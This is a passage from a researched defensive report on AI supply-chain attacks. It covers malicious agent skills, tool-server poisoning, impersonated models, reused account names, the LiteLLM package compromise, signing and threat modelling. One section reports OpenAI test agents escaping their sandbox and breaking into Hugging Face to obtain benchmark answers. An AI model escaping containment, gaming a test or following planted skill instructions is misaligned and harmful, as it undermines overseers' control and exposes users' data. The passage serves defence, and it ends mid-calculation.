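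A few attackers account for much of the malicious activity found so far. Liu's team linked 54.1% of its confirmed cases to one actor, and Guo's team traced 81% of the 703 malicious skills it collected to two accounts. One busy attacker can therefore change the measured rate from month to month. A list of approved sources would exclude such accounts even if nobody recognised their skills as malicious, unless the attacker could pass as an approved publisher.

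Liu and colleagues also found that 84.2% of the harmful features were in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% were in separate code files, so a scanner that checked only the scripts would miss most of them. Instruction files can contain commands as well as attempts to manipulate the model, and the categories for manipulative or hidden instructions made up 33.1% of the features.

Estimates for tool servers differ even more. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, studied the public MCP registry, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers, and found no tool poisoning. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers over the internet in July 2026 and flagged tool poisoning on 47, or 11.4%.

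Neither result settles the question. Kraishan's scanner recognised only openly worded instructions, and it recovered tool descriptions from just 4,238 repositories, so its count of zero covers fewer servers than it seems to. The 47 cases in *Exposed by Design* are warnings from an automated tool, and some may be false. When Kraishan hand-checked a sample of the census scanner's warnings about other kinds of weakness, only 56% were correct.

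Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of *flagged* MCP servers. This third figure has a different denominator from the first two. It describes how suspicious servers attack and doesn't measure how common they are.

### What review before listing can catch

A marketplace can check each plugin before publishing it. A careful reviewer would probably have questioned the ClawHub skills that required a program from an unknown address. Reading rankaj's code would have exposed it, since a weather tool has no reason to upload the agent's settings. But no review before publication could have found the malicious setup guide on skills.sh, because the attacker added it later.

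Careful reading is hard at scale. Guo and colleagues report that daily submissions on major platforms rose from under 50 to over 500 within weeks. If each review took 20 minutes, 500 submissions would require about 167 hours a day. A company that uses only two plugins could read both fairly easily, but it would have to read every supporting document as well as the main file.

Marketplaces therefore rely on scanners, whose test results can be misleading. Guo's team compared 12 detection tools. The strongest scanner built for skills found 98.4% of the attacks that used malicious code but did much worse on those that used instructions. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, ranked near the bottom on generated attacks covering many methods but at the top on skills collected from real marketplaces. Its detection rate differed by 66 percentage points between test sets.

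The likely reason is that 86.3% of the real malicious skills used the same trick, a fake requirement to install something. A scanner that detects this trick scores well until attackers change their method. Making a scanner stricter does not solve the problem either. In the same comparison, one tool designed for other purposes caught many attacks but also flagged 3,979 of 4,000 harmless skills.

Attacks written in plain language are especially hard for scanners to detect. *SkillsMetric* (2026) tested static analysis, which examines files without running them, on 266 malicious skills made by researchers. Attacks that relied on the meaning of their text produced a weak signal or none. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) describes how some attackers also adapt their skills to get past reviewers.

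A skill can pass several scanners and still be malicious. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* covers a campaign called TrojanPony, in which attackers copied well-known skills and added Windows malware. Researchers counted 487 affected repositories on 26 November 2026. One infected skill was still in a public directory, where it had passed three automated checks.

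Leaving the judgement to users is unlikely to work better. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites user studies in which many people struggled to identify malicious servers. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) observes that users often install skills without scrutiny because they trust the marketplace.

### Pinning and renewed approval

A company that had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15, keeping that exact version until someone approved another, would not have received the line of code that copied its emails. Pinning would also have protected someone who installed the Paperclip skills before 11 July, as long as the agent used only the saved files. Someone who installed them later would have pinned the malicious version.

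Pinning a tool server to an approved version helps only if that version is safe, and most malicious servers may never have had a safe version. Ox found that 82% of them were already malicious in the first version it observed.

A pinned file can also depend on something that is not pinned. In AIR's demonstration, the skill's text stayed the same while the web page it linked to changed, so comparing the skill's hashes would not have revealed the change. A company can avoid this by saving any linked instructions with the skill and preventing the agent from fetching new ones.

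A company that uses a remote tool server has no file to pin, just as with a model used over the internet. According to Ox's figures, 67% of servers ran on infrastructure that their publishers controlled, where outsiders cannot verify the code. The agent's software can save the server's address and tool descriptions and warn if they change. But the operator can still change what the server does without changing either, for example by making it keep a copy of everything the agent sends.

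Renewed approval requires someone to review each change before the agent uses it. In Kraishan's census, 40.6% of servers with more than one version had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Of these, 370 had moved to a different internet host. Most of the moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the agent's software could distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of tool descriptions, the text that tool poisoning alters.

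Frequent changes could lead people to approve updates out of habit. Half of the servers that changed at all did so on the day they first appeared. A prompt that only announces a new version gives people little reason to refuse it. Kraishan recommends that registries publish machine-readable differences between versions. The extra line in postmark-mcp would have stood out in such a comparison, whereas someone reading the whole file would have had to notice it at line 231.

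A company can avoid long delays to security fixes by reviewing small fixes quickly and reserving closer checks for changes to instructions, addresses or permissions.

### Narrow permissions

Restricting permissions can limit the damage when review fails. Government guidance on AI agents, as summarised in Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD’s ACSC and others to release guidance*, warns that giving an agent too many privileges increases the damage from a single compromise. Broad access is a risk even in a harmless plugin or skill, because anyone who later changes the code gains that access. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) therefore treats malicious intent and excessive authority as properties that researchers should measure separately.

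Blocking the weather tool from reading private settings or contacting unknown websites would have stopped rankaj. An agent barred from running downloaded programs could not have followed the Paperclip setup guide. Asking the user to confirm would have been weaker protection, because the guide presented the command as a normal installation step.

Permissions are less effective when an attack uses a function the plugin needs. An email tool must be allowed to send email, so limiting postmark-mcp to that function would not have stopped it from adding a hidden recipient. Catching the extra recipient would have required a separate check after the tool had prepared the message. A check inside the agent would have come too early, because the malicious code in the tool server ran after the agent had handed over the message.

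Limiting one plugin also doesn't always limit the whole agent. Even without network access, the company's expense skill could include an instruction to copy a receipt into a calendar entry, which would send the data to the calendar server. To prevent this, the company would have to control what information passes between plugins as well as what each plugin can do alone.

The table compares the four controls on the main cases.

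| Case | Review before listing | Pinning | Renewed approval | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub skills with fake requirements | Likely to help, if someone reads the instructions | No help; malicious from the start | No help | Stops the agent from installing malware, but not a user who does it by hand |
| rankaj | Likely to help | No help | No help | Blocks the theft |
| postmark-mcp | No help; early versions were clean | Keeps the clean version | Helps if the reviewer sees the added line | Needs a check on outgoing recipients |
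| Paperclip clones on skills.sh | No help at first listing | Helps only those who installed before 11 July | Helps if the reviewer reads the new setup guide | Blocks the attack if the agent cannot run downloads |
| AIR's linked instructions | Helps only if the reviewer rejects outside instructions | No help unless the linked page is saved too | No help; the skill did not change | Blocks the attack if the agent cannot fetch the page |

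Approving only trusted publishers would have helped in several of these cases, because the attackers used unfamiliar accounts or copied better-known projects. Popularity would again have been a poor way to choose publishers. The Paperclip clones were trending while they stole passwords, and Kraishan found almost no correlation between how many GitHub stars a server had and its security problems. Koi notes that the developer of postmark-mcp used his real name and had a record of legitimate projects, so a background check might have found no reason to refuse him.

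## What if the source's name is false or the supplier has been broken into?

An approved-source list protects a company only while each name on it belongs to the party the company meant to approve and that party controls what is released under the name. In May 2026, someone passed off malware as an OpenAI model. In March 2026, attackers released malicious versions of a widely used AI package under its real name, and in July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

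### A copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 to find and remove personal details in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Its address on Hugging Face is openai/privacy-filter. Addresses there give the account that publishes the model, then the model's name. Only one account can be called openai, but any account can publish a model called privacy-filter.

An attacker used an account called Open-OSS, an example of typosquatting, which means registering a name that people could mistake for a trusted one. The attacker didn't need a misspelling because "Open-OSS" sounds like an account a developer might use for open-source software.

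HiddenLayer found that the attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run one of its files. The Python file first ran decoy code that printed fake training results. It then called a function that was named like a check of the file's integrity but fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it out of sight. The attacker could change this command without touching the repository. On Windows, the command led to a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On Mac and Linux, it failed without an error message.

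In under 18 hours, the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names consisting of either a first and last name or an adjective and noun, followed by digits. This is good evidence that the likes were fake but weaker evidence that the downloads were, though a script can easily generate downloads too. Nobody knows how many people ran the file.

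Some of the suspicious accounts also followed an account called anthfu. On 24 April, anthfu had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical loader, which fetched its command from the same address. One was called DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the same attacker had probably been borrowing well-known names for two weeks.

An approved-source list containing the account name openai would have stopped this attack, because software compares names character by character. A hurried person can be misled by a familiar model card and a high download count, and that person might also be the one who adds new names to the list. Following the link to the hub from the developer's own website is safer than searching the hub for the model's name.

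### Names that change owners

A company can also approve the right account and later receive files from a stranger, because an account name can get a new owner. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, tested this for Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. When someone deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register its name. Programs that fetched a model by name would then download whatever the new owner had uploaded.

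Suppose the company with the gpt-oss assistant gets the embedding model for its document store from a small firm. If the firm deletes its account, the download fails and somebody will probably notice. But if another business buys the firm, the buyer may move the model to its own account. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the assistant keeps working. If the buyer later deletes the old account, an attacker can register the name and upload a model at the old address. The attacker's model takes priority over the redirect, and because nothing has stopped working, nobody at the company has had a reason to check.

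The researchers also used abandoned account names to reach the model catalogues of two large cloud companies. Google's Vertex AI, a service for running models, lets customers deploy some models directly from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano found models there whose publishers no longer had an account. They registered one of the publishers' old names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container that ran it. The container had only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

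The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the researchers gained the permissions of the endpoint running the model. They describe this as a first foothold in a customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code after both tests and don't report any criminal use of the method.

Google had put a green tick beside these models to show that it had verified they could run on Vertex AI, but a customer could easily take the tick as approval of the publisher. A company that approved everything in Google's catalogue would have been relying on an identity check that Google had not done.

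The researchers told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The scan could still miss a name that an attacker registers soon after its owner gives it up, because the account would exist again by the next scan. When the researchers published their work in September 2025, they said the general risk remained. They had found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects, and some models in the catalogue of Kaggle, Google's data science site, were vulnerable too.

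The researchers' main advice is to pin a model to an exact version. If a new owner's repository doesn't contain that version, the request should fail instead of loading the attacker's model. A company can also keep its own copy. Either way, it has to find every model name in its software, and the researchers found these names in default settings, example notebooks and documentation as well as in the main code. The company should also review an entry on its list of approved sources when the supplier closes, changes its name or gets a new owner.

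### What each check proves

Names are easy to copy, so defenders also use technical evidence about an artefact. The most common forms of evidence answer different questions.

A hash shows that a file matches the one used to compute the reference hash, but the reference must come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. If a web page offers both a file and its hash, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both, and the malicious file will match.

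A digital signature also shows who approved the file, or more exactly, whose key signed it. The publisher creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and makes the other public. With *H*(*m*) for the hash of model *m*, the publisher computes a signature *σ*, and anyone can then check it:

*σ* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*))

Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *σ*) = true or false

A signature check succeeds only if the file is unchanged and was signed with the matching private key. An attacker who breaks into a hub can replace a model there, but can't sign the replacement as the original publisher unless the publisher's private key is stored there too.

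The user still has to know which public key belongs to which publisher. Open-OSS could have signed its fake Privacy Filter with its own key, and the signature would have been valid. Anyone who stole OpenAI's private key could also produce valid signatures.

Signing only a model's weights would leave out the chat template and any Python code. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. Publishers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a free service that checks the publisher's login, issues a certificate valid for a few minutes and records the signature in a public log. Sigstore leaves the publisher no long-lived key to lose, but someone who takes over the login can still sign as the publisher.

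NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025. Signing protects fewer people outside that catalogue, because it works only if the user's software checks the signature. The standard Hugging Face loading command that Saraf and Balassiano describe takes a model's name and, optionally, a version, but no expected signer. The common loading patterns that Nguyen's team found on GitHub did not verify a model's origin either. Publishers have little reason to sign while few users check, and a company that required signatures would probably have to reject many of the models it wants to use.

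A build attestation is a signed statement about how a system made a file. It can record the source code version, the build steps and the hash of the result. A training attestation can do the same for the datasets, the base model and the training program. This helps expose someone who swaps the weights after training. But a user can't confirm the statement by repeating the training, and has to trust the system that signed it.

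A file with a valid attestation can still be malicious. In December 2024, attackers inserted a cryptocurrency miner into releases of Ultralytics, a popular package for image recognition. They had tampered with the project's automated build process, so the first malicious releases came with valid attestations from the real process. Those attestations helped investigators find where the tampering had happened. The attackers uploaded later malicious releases with a stolen access token. These had no attestations, which a careful installer could have treated as a warning.

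An AIBOM lists a system's components, but a signature on it proves only who made the list. The list is most useful after someone discovers a bad component, when a company needs to know quickly which of its systems contain it.

| Evidence | What a successful check shows | What the user needs beforehand | How an attacker could still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the reference | A reference from a safe place | Replace the reference, or alter the file before anyone records it |
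| Signature | A holder of the private key signed the file | The right public key or identity | Steal the key or take over the login |
| Build or training attestation | A known system stated how it made the file | A reason to trust that system | Tamper with what goes into the system |
| AIBOM | Someone listed the ingredients | A way to confirm the list | Leave something out or describe it falsely |

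Even perfect evidence of this kind can't show that the original is harmless. If an honest developer had unknowingly trained a model on poisoned web pages, the model would pass every check in the table, and the AIBOM might list the web archive that contained those pages.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. The attacker took several of the company's credentials and reached a limited set of internal datasets.

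The attacker got in by uploading a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users publish, and this one exploited flaws in the processing software. The first disclosure described two ways of running code on a server. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later, more precise timeline. One flaw made the server return its own files, including passwords and access tokens. The other, in how the software handled a template, let the attacker run code.

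Hugging Face did not yet know which model had driven the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse harmful requests so that it could test their hacking ability. In the test, ExploitGym, models try to find and exploit flaws in software. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install packages through an internal store. They used a previously unknown flaw in the store's software to reach the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and attacked it to get them.

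According to a longer technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents escaped on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on a single server to having administrative access to several groups of servers. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

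Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, which is the most important finding for people who download models. It also checked its own software packages and container images and found them clean. According to the later timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test. These are mainly Hugging Face's conclusions about its own systems, but outside forensic specialists took part in the investigation, and OpenAI's account doesn't contradict the conclusions.

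The outcome also depended on the agents' goal. They were looking for test answers and had no need to alter a model. They did change one of Hugging Face's private source repositories and start its automated checks, but the change never reached a release. An attacker who wanted to harm Hugging Face's users might have tried to do more with the same access, and the reports don't establish how far such an attempt would have gotten.

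If someone had replaced the weights of gpt-oss on the hub, a company that had saved the original hash would have noticed at its next download. A new user who took the file and the hash from the hub might not have. A signature from OpenAI could have protected the new user too, if OpenAI kept the signing key somewhere other than the hub and the user's software checked for the signature.

An attacker can publish under a genuine name without breaking into a hub. OpenAI's agents found access tokens for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform. In May, other OpenAI agents had already used exposed tokens to create a repository. Anyone with such a token could upload files as that user, and the files would pass an approved-source check without the real owner's knowledge.

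The agents also attacked the store that supplied OpenAI's own test environment. One of them got the store to save the agents' own container image under the name of a trusted one. A system that later requested the trusted image by name could have received the substitute, though OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran it. Companies often keep internal copies of approved artefacts so that they depend less on public sites, but the internal store then becomes another supplier that somebody can attack. Requesting an image by its hash, with the hash kept outside the store, would guard against this kind of substitution.

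Many companies would have both OpenAI and Hugging Face on their lists of approved sources, but a background check on either would hardly have shown that one would accidentally attack the other.

### How LiteLLM became malicious for 40 minutes

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. Programs that use it often hold access keys for those providers, which makes the package attractive to thieves.

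On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of litellm on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the code ran on installation, collected passwords and other sensitive files, and sent them to a remote server. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware could spread through Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers.

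Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that the first malicious version was released at 10:39 UTC. They say the two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them.

The attackers had reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a tool that scans software for known security flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its automated checks, and the compromised scanner exposed the token that LiteLLM used to upload releases to PyPI. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the wider campaign, which began with Trivy on 19 March, then spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and to KICS, another security scanner. It reached LiteLLM on 24 March and telnyx, another Python package, three days later.

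Many people install software automatically, so 40 minutes was enough for a large number of downloads. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reports Daniel Hnyk's count from PyPI's public download data. Hnyk put the period at 46 minutes and found 46,996 downloads of the two versions, just over 1,000 a minute. One organisation's automated systems can download a package many times, so the number of victims was probably much smaller.

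Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which did not restrict its version tightly enough to exclude the malicious code. A developer could therefore have installed that code by adding one of those packages, without choosing LiteLLM.

Asking the supplier might not have helped during the attack, and a cautious user who checked the project's official page could have been reassured. FutureSearch reports that the owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. It concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the author's accounts as well.

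A list that approved LiteLLM as a source would have let both malicious versions through. The package name was correct, the registry was the usual one and the upload token was genuine. The hash on PyPI would also have matched, because PyPI computes it from the file it receives.

Approving an exact version worked much better. LiteLLM's official container image used fixed versions of its dependencies and did not rely on the malicious packages. People who ran it were unaffected, according to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a Turkish university's copy of the project's notice. Waiting a day before installing any new release would also have avoided both malicious versions. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and it works only because somebody else installs the release early and reports the problem.

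LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists hashes for the versions the project audited after the attack. On 30 March, the project released a clean version from a rebuilt process with isolated environments and a stricter separation of the release step. That separation addresses the cause more directly than a better list of approved sources would. A company could reasonably have approved Trivy, a reputable tool, but a scanner that only needs to read code doesn't need the token used to publish it.

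### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described the general limit of such checks in his Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", published in 1984. His example was a compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. He explained how to alter one so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that would open any account.

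Anyone who read the compiler's source code could have found this change, so Thompson added another. Whenever the altered compiler compiled a compiler, it put both changes into the new one. He could then delete them from the source code, and compiling the clean source with the altered compiler would still produce another altered compiler. Thompson concluded that reading source code can never fully protect someone who runs programs that other people made.

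The programs that check hashes and signatures have the same problem, since a company usually gets those from somebody else too. In the simpler case of LiteLLM's stolen token, the attackers got in through a security tool the project had added.

David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, demonstrated a partial defense against Thompson's attack. A defender compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If builds are exactly repeatable and the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final file will be identical to the one the suspect compiler produces from its own source. A difference would reveal the hidden change, unless an attacker had sabotaged both compilers in the same way.

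The company could apply the same idea to some of the software its assistant runs on, but not to OpenAI's training run, because nobody can repeat that run exactly.

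## How does a threat model lead to a list of approved sources?

A company cannot fully check everything it takes from others, so it must decide which risks to reduce and which to accept. A threat model records the reasoning behind that decision, from the company's assets to the risk that remains after its checks. One possible result is a decision to restrict sources. This reduces expected losses most when checks miss many bad artefacts and when an installed artefact has the permissions to do a lot of damage.

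### A threat model for one company

The company with the gpt-oss assistant would start by listing its assets, which include the internal documents, the staff calendar, the receipts, and any passwords or access keys on the machine. The accuracy of the assistant's answers is also an asset, but it is easy to forget because nobody can steal it.

To check that nothing is missing, the company could use a scheme from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) divides a system into its environment (networks, computers and storage), software platform, models and data. The company can go through each threat and ask what it would affect in each of the four.

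The next step is to list possible attackers and what each could reach. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a taxonomy for this. According to the OECD, the taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge of how the model learns. An attacker may want to stop a system working, corrupt its results or extract private information.

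This company's potential attackers have different levels of access, from a stranger whose web pages may never reach OpenAI's training data to a re-publisher who controls the whole model file. They also include the skill's author, customers whose emails enter the document store, and anyone who steals a publisher's login.

The attacker's aim affects how much effort to expect. Most of the criminals in the cases so far wanted passwords and didn't care whose. A company that makes software for banks might also attract someone willing to build a backdoor for that company alone, and the usual scanners would be much less likely to catch it.

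The company then lists the routes an attacker could take. MITRE ATLAS is a public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems, based on real attacks and researchers' demonstrations. *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, a page in MITRE's related database of defences, D3FEND, reproduces the ATLAS entry for this kind of attack, which covers hardware, data and its labels, software, and the model itself. According to the entry, the attacker sometimes needs a second form of access to finish the attack. For example, a model with a backdoor that makes it leak documents also needs some way to send them out, and the company can block that even if it never finds the backdoor.

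Cisco, which sells networking and security products, has a more detailed list. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) describes 22 types of supply-chain threat in four groups: dangerous files, altered models, compromised packages or distribution, and harm while the system runs. It lists 14 more for the Model Context Protocol. In one example, an attacker registers a tool under the same name as a legitimate database tool but with higher priority, so the agent calls the attacker's version. The company could have the same problem if it approved its calendar tool by name only.

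For each route, the company records the checks it already has. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework has tables that pair each threat with defences and likely effects. Kressel and colleagues match threats to NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies generally use, and add questions for assessors to ask. They identify 100 controls that may need extra attention in an AI system. The company should count a check as a defence only for the routes it covers, so an antivirus scan does not count as a defence against a backdoor in the weights.

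The risk left after these checks is the residual risk, which the company can accept, reduce further or transfer to an insurer. Kressel and colleagues record it separately for every threat. One defence they recommend is choosing suppliers carefully. For models from outside suppliers, however, they note a significant limit: this would not help if attackers had compromised a trusted source without its knowledge.

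The table gives a possible result for the company.

| Route | What the attacker can do | Existing check | What remains | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web text in OpenAI's training data | Post pages | OpenAI's filters, which the company cannot inspect | An undiscovered backdoor | Accept the risk, but limit what the assistant may do |
| Altered compressed copy | Change the weights or template | Scan of the file | A backdoor or hidden instruction | Take the model only from OpenAI and compress it in-house |
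| Malicious skill | Write instructions and scripts | A member of staff reads them | Tricks the reader misses | Approve the author and one version; block network access |
| Dishonest tool server | Keep or change what the agent sends | Warning if the tool descriptions change | Secret copying of data | Approve the operator; send calendar data only |
| Stolen publisher login | Release files under the real name | Check of the publisher's name | A malicious update | Fix the version; review updates |
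| Hostile email in the document store | Write text the model will read | Filter for suspicious text | Instructions the filter misses | Limit the agent's functions |

Restricting sources is part of the decision for the compressed copy, the skill and the tool server. It does little about the stolen login and nothing about the email. The company already relies on OpenAI to handle the first risk in the table, and formally approving OpenAI would not change that.

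### Where the frameworks stop

A company could read every framework and still not know which threat to deal with first. The Coalition for Secure AI's tables describe effects such as "model misbehavior" but don't give probabilities or rank the threats by importance. Vassilev and colleagues meant their taxonomy to provide a common language for later standards and guides. According to Vassilev, the 2025 edition updated the material on supply-chain attacks and added an index that lets other documents refer precisely to a single attack. That makes threat models easier to compare, but it doesn't rank the threats in them.

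Some frameworks also indicate which risks are more serious. Cisco's supply-chain and protocol lists give severity levels, but these measure how bad an attack would be, not how likely it is at this company. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security advice, has a Top 10 for applications built on language models. Its contributors presumably chose the most important risks, but they chose them for such applications in general, so the list is the same for an assistant that can only read documents and one that can issue payments.

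ATLAS now includes evidence of whether attackers have used a technique, which helps a company separate demonstrated threats from theoretical ones. Cunningham (2026) describes an expansion that added techniques, defences, case studies and a filter for the maturity of each technique. insidejob's *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS entry, labels supply-chain compromise "Realized", which means that someone has observed it in a real attack. The label does not show frequency, so a technique that criminals have used once may have the same label as one they use daily.

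Chang and colleagues suggest how an organisation could set its own order. It would first consider its business priorities, risk appetite, industry, legal duties and system design, then recent attacks, and then the techniques its defences handle worst. This is sensible, but the organisation has to supply nearly all the facts.

The frameworks' publishers also disagree about what the other frameworks cover. The Coalition for Secure AI wrote in June 2025 that ATLAS and two frameworks from Google and Microsoft paid too little attention to provenance, to checking that files are unchanged, and to models from untrusted sources. Some of that criticism may be out of date, because ATLAS has grown since then. Chang and colleagues judged that ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists each covered the supply chain only partly. They gave their own framework full marks on all seven dimensions, but they chose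 those dimensions themselves, so the score is weak evidence that their framework is the best. A company would probably do well to use one framework as its main checklist and look through another for anything the first one misses.

### What eight governments advise

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) released advice on this subject in October 2025 and published a joint revision on 5 March 2026 with cyber security agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The advice is for organisations that build AI systems and those that buy them.

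The agencies recommend getting models from trusted and reputable providers where possible. They call this a simple and effective way to reduce the risk of poisoned or altered models, but add that it "does not eliminate all risk". They also say that organisations should treat everything from the web as untrusted. A company can follow both recommendations by using a provider's reputation to decide what to download and still testing the files it gets from approved suppliers.

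The agencies advise organisations to quarantine outside data on an isolated system, scan it automatically for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. According to the Australian centre's list of changes, the March revision added this advice, along with advice to test a model's performance and to revise risk management when adopting AI.

Quarantine works well for malicious code, which can do little harm on an isolated machine, but it is less useful for poisoned text. The agencies acknowledge that poisoning is hard to detect in large, complex datasets, especially if someone tampered with the data at the source. They conclude that prevention often works better than detection for data. The argument for choosing sources carefully depends mainly on this conclusion, which the experiments with a few hundred poisoned documents support.

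The agencies also tell organisations to keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and to test each new version before approving it. Approval therefore covers exact versions as well as sources. Applying the same rule to software packages would probably have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases.

Some of the agencies' other advice is harder to follow than it sounds. They suggest rebuilding a model from the developer's published components and instructions, then comparing checksums. A company can do this for a compressed copy, but not for a training run. They also suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt hidden malware. That may damage a program hidden in the weights, but some backdoors are designed to appear only after compression.

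The agencies also acknowledge that hashes and signatures can't be used to detect changes made before publication, among other limits. More security tools for AI are appearing, but the agencies say the tools' effectiveness "can be hard to verify" and tell users to do their own assessments. Performance tests need trustworthy reference data, because a comparison with tampered data would be worthless.

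The agencies use "where possible" to express a preference, and do not tell organisations to refuse everything from unapproved sources. They leave each organisation to set priorities from its own risk assessment. They report that attackers are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but do not say how often this happens. A company that wants to refuse unapproved sources by default therefore has to justify that policy itself.

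### Estimating the expected loss

A simple formula can help:

expected yearly loss = *N* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

Here *N* is the number of artefacts the company takes in a year, *p* is the chance that any one of them is malicious, *d* is the chance that the company's checks catch a malicious one, and *L* is the loss if they don't. "Expected" means the average over many imaginary years, although in most years the loss would be zero.

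All the numbers in the following example are illustrative. Suppose a company takes 200 artefacts a year from anyone who offers them. One in 1,000 is malicious, the checks catch half of those, and each one they miss costs $5 million:

200 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.5) × $5,000,000 = $500,000

Now suppose the company accepts artefacts only from approved sources, and that this cuts the chance of a malicious one to 1 in 100,000. Everything else stays the same:

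200 × 0.00001 × (1 − 0.5) × $5,000,000 = $5,000

The company could instead continue to accept artefacts from anyone but improve its checks until they catch 95% of malicious ones. It could also isolate each artefact so well that a successful attack costs $500,000:

200 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.95) × $500,000 = $5,000

The approved-source list reduces the expected loss as much as better checks and isolation do together. The list makes *p* a hundred times smaller, while better checks make the chance of a miss ten times smaller and isolation makes the loss ten times smaller.

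The benefit of adding a list therefore depends on what the company already does. With *p*₁ for the chance without a list and *p*₂ for the chance with one, a list saves:

*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × (1 − *d*) × *L*

This comes to $495,000 a year with weak checks and wide permissions, where restricting sources matters most. With strong checks and isolation already in place, it comes to only $4,950, which might not pay for the staff time needed to run the list.

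The artefacts in this report differ on both counts. The source matters a lot for a downloaded model that controls an agent with access to email and customer records, because nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading it, and its permissions could let a failure do serious harm. The source matters much less for a short script that a programmer can read and that runs on a machine with no network access or secrets. The 95% figure may be realistic for known kinds of malicious code. But *d* may be close to zero for a backdoor designed to escape the company's scanner, and the company can then rely only on its choice of source and its limits on permissions.

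The example slightly overstates the benefit of the approved-source list by keeping *d* the same. Crude malware mostly comes from strangers. Malicious artefacts from an approved source are more likely to involve a stolen login or unnoticed poisoning, which are harder to detect. But even if the checks caught none of these artefacts, the loss with the list would only double, to $10,000, while a mistake about *p* could change the result far more.

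*N* also depends on whether each new version counts as a separate artefact. If each of the 200 artefacts had a new version every month and the company installed them all, *N* would be 2,400 a year. At the same *p*, the expected loss without a list would rise from $500,000 to $6 million. That estimate is too pessimistic, because an update from a publisher with a clean record is probably safer than a first download from an unknown one. Still, postmark-mcp and LiteLLM became dangerous through new versions, so a company that counts only first downloads will underestimate the risk. Pinning versions reduces *N* because the company installs fewer updates.

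### How badly anyone knows p

Two counts from earlier show the range of possible values. Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face found five malicious models, all in GGUF format, and the site had 226,310 GGUF repositories:

341 ÷ 2,857 ≈ 0.119, or about 1 in 8

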